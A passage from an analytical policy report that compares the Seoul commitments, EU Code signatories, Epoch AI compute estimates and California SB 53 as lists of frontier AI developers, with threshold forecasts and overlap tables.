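The companies near the threshold are much less certain to belong on the list. Epoch AI estimated training compute for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and chips, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, from parameters and data. Huawei's estimate is rated high-precision but ranges from about 4 x 10^24 to 3 x 10^25 FLOP, and Aramco's range is wider. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, presumably a rounded figure. Even if that figure is exact, Inflection could be on the list without being covered by the law, because the list includes models at the threshold and the EU's presumption applies only above it.

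A threshold of 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP would remove all three borderline developers and leave nine. A threshold of 3 x 10^25 would leave six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. The count of 12 is therefore less exact than it looks, although most of the uncertainty is about companies that few people would call leaders.

The choice also affects the share of frontier developers with a safety framework. Six of the 12 developers (50%) had published one, according to METR's December 2025 count: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Leaving out the borderline developers raises the share to six of nine (67%), and among the five almost certain ones it is 100%.

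The list also covers models trained at any time, so a developer stays on it after it stops training large models. Zhipu is on it because of two GLM-4 models. In the later Epoch AI table, its 2025 models GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 are at 4.4 x 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. A count of companies that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in the past year might leave Zhipu out.

### What later data adds

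The later table, which includes models up to December 2025, adds Alibaba. It gives Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a speculative estimate of 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP. The estimate could be off by a factor of 31 either way, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch AI had for Huawei. Alibaba would still be a reasonable addition to the count, since it was one of the most active developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 11 notable models from Alibaba in 2025, behind only OpenAI and Google.

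The report takes its model data from a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database. Its chart of training compute in the United States and China also labels Qwen3-Max, and no other labelled model adds a developer above the threshold. The database may be missing other developers above the threshold, because Epoch AI adds models regularly and describes it as non-exhaustive. Stanford HAI similarly warns that the data is "not a census".

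The later data also has less information than the list of 33 about some models. The list has an estimate of 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but the later table has none. Without that estimate, xAI is the only developer on the list above California's threshold, although Anthropic's computing capacity suggests that it has crossed the threshold too.

No outside estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights and training details private. The gap began before 2026, and the later table lists GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from November 2025, as "Unknown". In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP.

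Someone has probably used more compute since. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 would have used more than 3 x 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026.

Stanford HAI argues that analysts can still estimate training compute when developers don't report it. Analysts could do this for GPT-4, but it has become much harder because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameters, training data size or training length for several of their largest models. Benchmark scores don't help much either. The newest models reason at length before answering, so their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer, and Epoch AI doesn't use its benchmark-based method of estimating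 training compute on such models. Training methods also improve, so a newer model can match an older one's score with less training compute, and a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the newer model's compute.

### Developers that the count misses

A developer can be missing from the list because it has never announced its largest model. The list includes one model that was still in training, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but only because Meta had published enough about it to estimate its training compute.

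Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The shares were 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax, which both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. Shares of actual operations would be different from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

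Unreleased models affect the count of developers less than the count of models, because a company like OpenAI is already on the list for its released models. They can change the developer count when a company has released no large model. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded start-up with no product, could have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders would have no way to estimate the compute it used.

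Compute-based counts may be missing MiniMax, even though its models are public. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of its video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Under their mid-range assumptions about prices and chip speeds, $18 million would buy roughly 7 x 10^24 FLOP and $51 million about 2 x 10^25. MiniMax may therefore have crossed the EU threshold, although the middle estimate is below it.

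The count also leaves out companies that build on other developers' models. Epoch AI counts Llama 3.1 405B once, no matter how many companies have fine-tuned it. That is sensible for most fine-tuning, which takes little compute. But a company that used 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP to train Llama further would become the provider of a new model under the EU's guidelines, and Epoch AI's rule might still exclude that company.

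It's harder to decide what to count when a developer trains a small model on text from a larger one. Suppose a company trained a large model with 5 x 10^25 FLOP, then used its output to train a smaller one with 5 x 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model is below the EU threshold if only its own run counts, and above it if the larger model's training counts too. Epoch AI raises this question without settling it. The answer doesn't change the number of developers if one company trained both models, but it can if the larger model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

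Some developers do well with training compute far below the EU threshold. The later table lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 at 3.4 and 4.0 x 10^24 FLOP, at most 40% of the threshold, yet Epoch AI describes DeepSeek as having come close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is also below the threshold, at 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training on reasoning tasks after pre-training can cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. A compute-based count would include a developer that spent the larger amount and could leave out one that spent the smaller amount, even if their models were equally good.

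## Do fixed thresholds keep picking out the frontier?

When EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, four known models had been trained with more than its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33. Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in companies well behind the leaders. It can also miss leading models, because some need less compute than their predecessors. So far, the bigger problem with the EU's threshold is that it includes too many models, while California's mainly misses good ones.

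### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute that the world uses for AI. Epoch AI's data suggested that it was growing 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chip supply gave 3.4-fold. They trusted the chip forecast more and gave it three times the weight:

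(3 x 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year

They assume that developers will use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 x 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of that year's training compute, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9%. Epoch AI's data has 11 models in the top band, which used about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP in total, or about 1.1 x 10^25 each on average. For future years, a simulation fills each band with models of random size until the compute runs out.

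The result depends heavily on the largest model's share of the total. If that share is half, at most two models can be that size, compared with 20 if it is 5%. Kumar and Manning favour smaller shares because they expect more developers to reach the largest scale. Their forecast therefore isn't evidence that the number of frontier developers will grow, because they assumed it would.

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It expects the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year. It assumes that the number of notable models released each year will grow by 18%, and that the sizes of their training runs, relative to the largest, will be distributed as in the past.

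The table shows the median forecasts, with Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI's figures appear to be for the start of the following year.

| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
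| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

Epoch AI's 2029 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion. The two forecasts agree fairly well until 2026, but they aren't independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database.

Kumar and Manning also expect 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, close to their figures of 23 above 10^25 in 2024 and 24 above 10^26 in 2026. To keep covering about 25 models, a threshold would have to rise tenfold every two years.

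Both forecasts count models, not developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 companies. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 companies, which is probably too many because the leading companies release new large models every year but are each counted only once.

Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but that is a weak test because they built the method on data from the same years. Later counts are better evidence. Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and 33 about five months later. At that rate, the count would have reached about 46 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast of 45. The match may be partly luck, since models can enter the data months after release.

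No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a summary on a compliance website, reports more than 30 models for May 2026. Epoch AI had already counted 30 in April 2025, so the newer figure doesn't show how many models have crossed the threshold since.

So far, the forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 look too high. Public estimates put only three above it: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2025 and less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. Secrecy explains part of the gap, but some developers also chose to train smaller models.

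### Leading models that need less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known example. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world, but at an estimated 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP, it was probably above the EU's threshold and below California's.

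OpenAI saved compute by training the model more after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI didn't apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have needed more time, experiments and training data. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure not to wait, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

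GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than about 6 x 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was bigger than most of its competitors but didn't clearly outperform them.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed many of the best models of 2025, but not necessarily their developers, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to count. OpenAI would qualify if GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the range estimated from hardware is above that. The threshold could still miss companies that have only trained efficient models, such as DeepSeek.

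The trend toward smaller models may also be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would substantially increase the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't yet check this.

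### Which operations to count

Training compute is also getting harder to add up. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and further training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for ordinary training. If a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that alone would take:

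2 x 10^11 x 10^13 = 2 x 10^24 FLOP

This is a fifth of the EU threshold. *Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. That would presumably include attempts the model learned from, but it's less clear whether to count those the developer discarded.

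The AI Act only partly settles how to count distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output. Heim and Koessler point out that a recital includes synthetic data generation in the total compute, which should cover running the larger model but not necessarily training it. The Commission's guidelines are clearer about the lower threshold for general-purpose models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant counts as general-purpose if the larger model it derives from did.

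Fine-tuning mostly affects how many models are counted. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted each released version separately would count more models but the same number of developers.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

According to Heim and Koessler, better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

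Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in 1.4 to 3.9 years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 might therefore be as good as one trained with 10^26 in 2025.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, go further and argue that compute thresholds have no basis in technical reality. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million parameters that identifies objects in images scored 81.7 on a standard benchmark, while a Google model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. But the smaller model is specialized, while Google's can do many other things. The example shows that a small model can be excellent at one task, which matters for judging risk, but it isn't evidence that the model's developer is at the frontier of general-purpose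 AI.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about one dangerous capability should lower it as models need less compute to reach that capability. Someone counting frontier developers should raise it, because the leading models keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Kumar and Manning's median estimate is right, the EU threshold will cover 77 models by the end of 2026, about four to eight times as many.

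### A threshold relative to the largest run

One alternative to a fixed threshold is to cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Its main advantage is that nobody would have to keep revising the threshold.

A threshold of one tenth of the largest training run works well on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The largest run was Grok-3, at 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 4.6 x 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each had a model above it, and they are the same five developers whose place on the full list is almost certain.

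The main weakness is that the threshold depends on one model, whose training compute may be secret. If Grok-3 had used 15% more compute than Epoch AI estimated, Google and Meta would fall below the threshold. A single company could also push its competitors below it by training a much larger model. A run of 3 x 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 3 x 10^26, and of the models on that list, only xAI's would still be above it.

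The median may also make the yearly count look steadier than it is. The 90% range is roughly 6 to 35 models, and the actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

Developers also need to know in advance whether a rule will cover them. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator measures the largest model every three months and uses that figure until the next measurement. A company planning a long training run would still have to guess what the threshold would be when the run finished.

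Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a worse model. This is convincing for the leading developers, since a company planning a run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 98% to get under the EU threshold of 10^25. It is much less convincing near the threshold. A developer planning 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 x 10^24 and lose only a tenth of its compute, or shift work into activities that the regulator doesn't count. Evasion should therefore mostly involve borderline companies.

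### A capability test

A capability test would cover models that perform about as well as the best ones, however much compute they used. The Seoul commitments and the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities both describe this kind of test. It would have included GPT-5 without any argument over its training compute, and it would leave out large models that perform poorly.

The main weakness of capability thresholds is measurement, because results depend on which tests a regulator chooses and how much effort the testers put into getting good answers from the model. Heim and Koessler consider capability evaluations a better guide to risk than compute, but unsuitable as a first filter because nobody can run them before training. A developer could also evade the test by submitting an early version and waiting until afterward to do the training that improves its score.

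A fixed pass mark would go out of date as well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities will likely become widely available in less than a year. The test would therefore have to compare each model with the current leading models.

Safety regulators would also want different thresholds from researchers who are counting developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety because estimates of risk are uncertain. That is sensible for preventing harm, but a lower threshold would add companies that aren't at the frontier to the count.

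EU law already considers both compute and capability, since a provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company with a weak model at 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of an exemption than one with a weak model at 10^26. If the Commission granted many exemptions, the EU roster could stay close to the frontier with the threshold unchanged.

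### A company's spending or revenue

A rule could instead cover companies whose AI research spending or revenue exceeds a set amount, which avoids the question of which operations went into which model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The figures are uncertain because they rely on press reports, but a spending rule would have tracked OpenAI's growth, which a count of training compute would have missed.

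A spending threshold would probably also last longer than a compute threshold. At OpenAI's rate of growth, spending would take about four years to rise tenfold, while training compute, growing fivefold a year, takes less than a year and a half.

The main weakness of spending and revenue thresholds is that they don't measure how good a company's models are. A rich company with mediocre models would count, and an efficient developer might not. Research spending is also usually private. Revenue is easier to find but includes sales unrelated to AI, so California uses it only in combination with compute. California's revenue test can therefore remove a company from the roster but can't add one with an efficient model.

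Owners could try to avoid a revenue or spending test by splitting research and sales between separate companies. California's affiliate rule blocks this for revenue. A spending test would need a similar rule, and probably another for computing that a partner provides below cost.

The relative threshold seems the best starting point for a researcher counting developers, because she can apply it to existing estimates. She could then add companies whose models come close to the leaders on benchmarks. That might bring in DeepSeek, which all of the compute thresholds would miss.

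### Plans to change the figures

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By September, France and Germany were both pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

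On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, tripling the threshold would exclude the French company Mistral, and raising it to 10^26 FLOP would leave only Anthropic and xAI. Newer models from Google, Meta and OpenAI have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP since then.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That work could have made the roster less dependent on compute. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold seems not to have changed by November.

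New York adopted California's revenue test but left the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold will probably last through most of 2027, because the state's review of its definitions is still pending and only the legislature can act on it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 24 to 47 during that year.

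## How far do the lists agree?

Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are on all four lists. The Seoul commitments, the EU Code, Epoch AI's compute-based count and the likely roster for California's SB 53 together include 36 companies, 23 of which appear on just one list.

In the table below, the Code column uses the signatories as of September 2026. The compute column uses the 12 developers from Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus Alibaba, based on a later estimate. The SB 53 column is a reconstruction, and "Likely" marks the five companies that most probably meet both the compute and revenue tests.

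| Developer | Seoul | EU Code | Compute of 10^25 FLOP or more | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter | Yes | Likely |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Likely |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Inflection AI | Yes | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | Yes | Unlikely |
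| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Aramco | No | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| ByteDance | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Huawei | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Alibaba | No | No | Later estimate only | Unclear |
| 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
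| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |

### How much the lists overlap

The Seoul list includes nine of the 12 compute-based developers (75%), who make up 45% of its 20 names. The Code includes five of the 12 (42%), who make up 23% of its 22 names. The next table gives the overlap for each pair of lists, meaning the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It leaves Alibaba out of the compute list and counts only the five likely companies for SB 53.

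| Lists compared | Names on both | Names on either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and SB 53 | 5 | 12 | 42% |
| Seoul and compute | 9 | 23 | 39% |
| Seoul and EU Code | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Seoul and SB 53 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| EU Code and compute | 5 | 29 | 17% |
| EU Code and SB 53 | 4 | 23 | 17% |

The highest figure is partly a result of how the lists were made. Any model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25, and the SB 53 reconstruction relies on some of the same Epoch AI estimates.

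The two voluntary lists overlap less with each other than the Seoul list does with the compute-based count. They share nine names, but 11 companies signed only at Seoul and 13 signed only the Code. None of those 13 is on the compute list, so the combined list of 33 still includes nine of the 12 developers with a large enough model, and the share of its names that qualify falls to 27%.

Counting only the companies that signed both texts works a little better. Five of those nine qualify (56%), and the four that don't are Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Microsoft. But this method would leave out Meta.

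These figures also depend on the date of each list. Of the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments, eight are on today's compute list. That is 50% of those signatories and 67% of the 12 developers on the list. Of the four companies that signed later, only NVIDIA is on the compute list. The share of listed developers that had signed therefore rose to 75%, while the share of signatories on the list fell to 45%.

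The count in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* is from June 2025, over a year before the latest version of the Code's list. The difference in dates doesn't distort the comparison much, because the Code has had the same five qualifying signatories since August 2025. Their share of the names on the list has changed, from 19% in August 2025 to 17% when the European Commission listed 28 full signatories and xAI, and then to 23% after the list shrank.

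### Signatories without a large enough model

Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories have no model on Epoch AI's list. This is over-coverage only if someone uses the Seoul list to count frontier developers.

Amazon and Microsoft have the best case for belonging on the compute list. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But a company that owns chips may rent them out instead of training its own models. One large data centre, which Epoch AI calls Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. It would presumably count towards Amazon's total in a list of chip owners and Anthropic's in a list of model developers.

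The five developers that used (rather than owned) the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), are the same five companies that SB 53 likely covers. The agreement is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on estimates for individual training runs. But Epoch AI began with the American companies that its researchers knew best, so it can't rule out a Chinese developer of similar size.

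Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is in that top five, but a company far below it could still train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft's absence from the compute list is better evidence that it hasn't crossed this threshold than Amazon's is, because Epoch AI searched Microsoft's releases more thoroughly. If both companies had crossed it, 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories (55%) and seven of the 22 Code signatories (32%) would qualify.

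IBM and Cohere also signed both texts, but there is much less reason to think that either has trained a model of this size. Ranking companies by the number of pledges signed would put both above Meta. Cohere would look especially close to the frontier because it has also published a safety framework.

Samsung signed only the Seoul pledge. Its framework covers only on-device AI, and a model that fits on a phone is usually far too small to need 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Samsung could have larger models in its data centres, but it isn't on either of the lists that depend on compute.

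The remaining six are 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute. MiniMax may be the closest to qualifying, because of its Hailuo 02 video model. Each signatory found to have a large enough model would add five percentage points to the Seoul list's 45%.

### Large developers that didn't sign

Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei are on the compute-based list but not the Seoul list. ByteDance is the strongest evidence that the Seoul list leaves out frontier developers, because Aramco and Huawei are barely above the compute threshold. An error of 10% in either estimate would be enough to remove that company from the compute-based list. Huawei's estimate has some extra support, because Epoch AI notes that the company published a comparison of its compute use with that of other models.

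The case for counting ByteDance is much stronger, because the company would fall below the threshold only if the true compute of its Doubao-pro model were less than 40% of Epoch AI's estimate. On the mid-2025 data, the Seoul list therefore has one clear omission and two doubtful ones.

The Code omits seven of the 12: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA and Zhipu. Most of these have estimates close to the threshold or may not offer a large model in the EU. Meta is the exception. Its own published figures put it well above the threshold, which makes its omission the Code's most serious error and the easiest to find.

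Mistral is the reverse case, since both pledges include it but its place on the compute list is uncertain. Mistral, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the five developers on all of the first three lists. But Mistral's largest estimate is 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI inferred from an earlier model's details, the training cluster and benchmark scores. If the true figure were less than half of that, only four companies would be on all three lists. If Mistral stayed on them and Amazon and Microsoft had both crossed the threshold, there would be seven.

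### Changing the compute list

The compute list could easily change as Epoch AI revises its estimates. A later Epoch AI table cuts the estimate for Grok-3 from 4.6 x 10^26 to 3.5 x 10^26 FLOP and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6 x 10^25 to 2.7 x 10^25, both by about a quarter. These two cuts don't affect the count because both models are still well above 10^25. Cutting every developer's estimate by the same proportion would remove Aramco, Huawei and Inflection from the list and leave the other nine.

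A stricter test removes every developer whose largest estimate is less than 2.2 times the threshold, because 2.2 times is the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates. This also drops Mistral and NVIDIA. The test is probably too strict for NVIDIA, whose estimate doesn't rely on benchmark scores.

The table shows how the results change under these tests and several others. "Coverage" is the share of the compute-based developers that are on the list, and "qualifying" is the share of names on the list that are compute-based developers.

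| Compute list used | Developers | Seoul coverage | Seoul qualifying | Code coverage | Code qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | 12 | 75% | 45% | 42% | 23% |
| Without Inflection | 11 | 73% | 40% | 45% | 23% |
| Without Aramco, Huawei and Inflection | 9 | 89% | 40% | 56% | 23% |
| Only estimates above 2.2 x 10^25 | 7 | 86% | 30% | 57% | 18% |
| 10^26 FLOP, mid-2025 estimates | 2 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 9% |
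| 10^26 FLOP, five likely SB 53 companies | 5 | 100% | 25% | 80% | 18% |
| With Alibaba | 13 | 69% | 45% | 38% | 23% |
| With Alibaba and Moonshot | 14 | 64% | 45% | 36% | 23% |
| With Amazon and Microsoft | 14 | 79% | 55% | 50% | 32% |

Removing Inflection, whose own figure is exactly at the threshold, takes away one of the Seoul list's matches and hardly changes its coverage. Also removing Aramco and Huawei, two of the list's three omissions, raises its coverage to 89%, with ByteDance the only developer missing.

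At 10^26 FLOP, both voluntary lists appear to cover the frontier almost perfectly. The mid-2025 estimates put only Anthropic and xAI above that line, and both companies signed both texts. Two companies are weak evidence, especially when the estimate for Anthropic is speculative. The five companies likely covered by SB 53 are a better test, and the Code covers 80% of them because Meta did not sign it.

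Leaving aside Chinese developers, the SB 53 roster could have four to seven members. Every candidate signed at Seoul, so the Seoul list covers 100% of the roster at any of those sizes. Meta is the only candidate missing from the Code. If ByteDance also met both of California's tests, the Seoul list would cover five of the six companies most likely to be on the roster (83%), and the Code would cover four (67%).

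### The Code's safety chapter

Restricting the Code to its Safety and Security chapter changes nothing, since all 22 companies appear to have signed it.

One could instead count only the seven signatories classified earlier as developers of very large models. Five of these seven are on the compute list (71%), compared with 23% of all Code signatories, and all seven also signed at Seoul. But coverage stays at 42%, because removing signatories does not add companies that did not sign, such as Meta.

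Without xAI, the Code would include only four of the 12 developers (33%), and 19% of its 21 names would qualify.

### Developers that crossed after mid-2025

Alibaba is the best candidate for the updated compute list. According to Alibaba Cloud, its Qwen3-Max model has over 1 trillion parameters and Alibaba pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens. To reach the threshold, this mixture-of-experts model would have to use:

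10^25 / (6 x 3.6 x 10^13) ≈ 46 billion active parameters

That is about 4.6% of the total. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP would correspond to about 69 billion active parameters.

Judging by Alibaba's other models, Qwen3-Max could fall on either side of the threshold. A smaller model in the same Qwen3 series uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token, or 9.4%. At that ratio, Qwen3-Max would have used about 2.0 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The later Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4.0%, according to NVIDIA. At 4.0%, Qwen3-Max would have used about 8.6 x 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

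The case is stronger for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 95 billion active parameters. It would reach 10^25 FLOP with about 17.5 trillion training tokens, roughly half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens again, the total would be about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba therefore probably belongs on an up-to-date list, even if its first qualifying model wasn't the one that Epoch AI estimated.

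Moonshot, another Chinese developer, is a less certain case. Its Kimi website says that the Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into small sub-networks called experts, and uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. That is about 1.8% of the experts, or 50 billion parameters if the experts contained the whole model. Other parts of such a model run on every token, so the figure of 65 billion active parameters in *On Kimi K3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is plausible. At that size, Moonshot would have needed to train on about 26 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

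The post argues that Moonshot very likely trained Kimi K3 on more tokens than would make the best use of its computing power. That makes a total above 26 trillion tokens more plausible but doesn't establish it. Counting training done after pre-training would also make it easier for Alibaba and Moonshot to cross the threshold.

Adding both companies lowers the Seoul list's coverage from 75% to 64%. At the 10^25 threshold, the Seoul list's coverage is therefore highest when measured against a compute list that is more than a year old. An updated search might find other developers too, but it could equally add Amazon or Microsoft, which would raise coverage.

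In all of these tests, the Seoul list contains Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI whenever the compute list does, and it covers at least 64% of the developers on the compute list. The Code never covers more of them than the Seoul list does, because every Code signatory with a qualifying model also signed at Seoul. At most about a third of the Code's signatories have a qualifying model in any version.

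The claim that most Seoul signatories don't qualify is weaker, since it is false if both Amazon and Microsoft have crossed the threshold. The Code's coverage is the least stable figure, ranging from 36% to 100% depending mostly on the cutoff.

### Published comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of all four lists. The closest is METR's check of the 20 Seoul signatories against published safety frameworks. METR didn't sort the companies by model size, but the twelve frameworks it later counted can be split that way.

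Six of the nine Seoul signatories on the compute list (67%) had published a framework: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six of the other 11 (55%) had published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. One more framework from the second group would raise its share to 64%, so these figures are only weak evidence that signatories with very large models were more likely to keep the promise to publish.

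## Where do Chinese developers appear?

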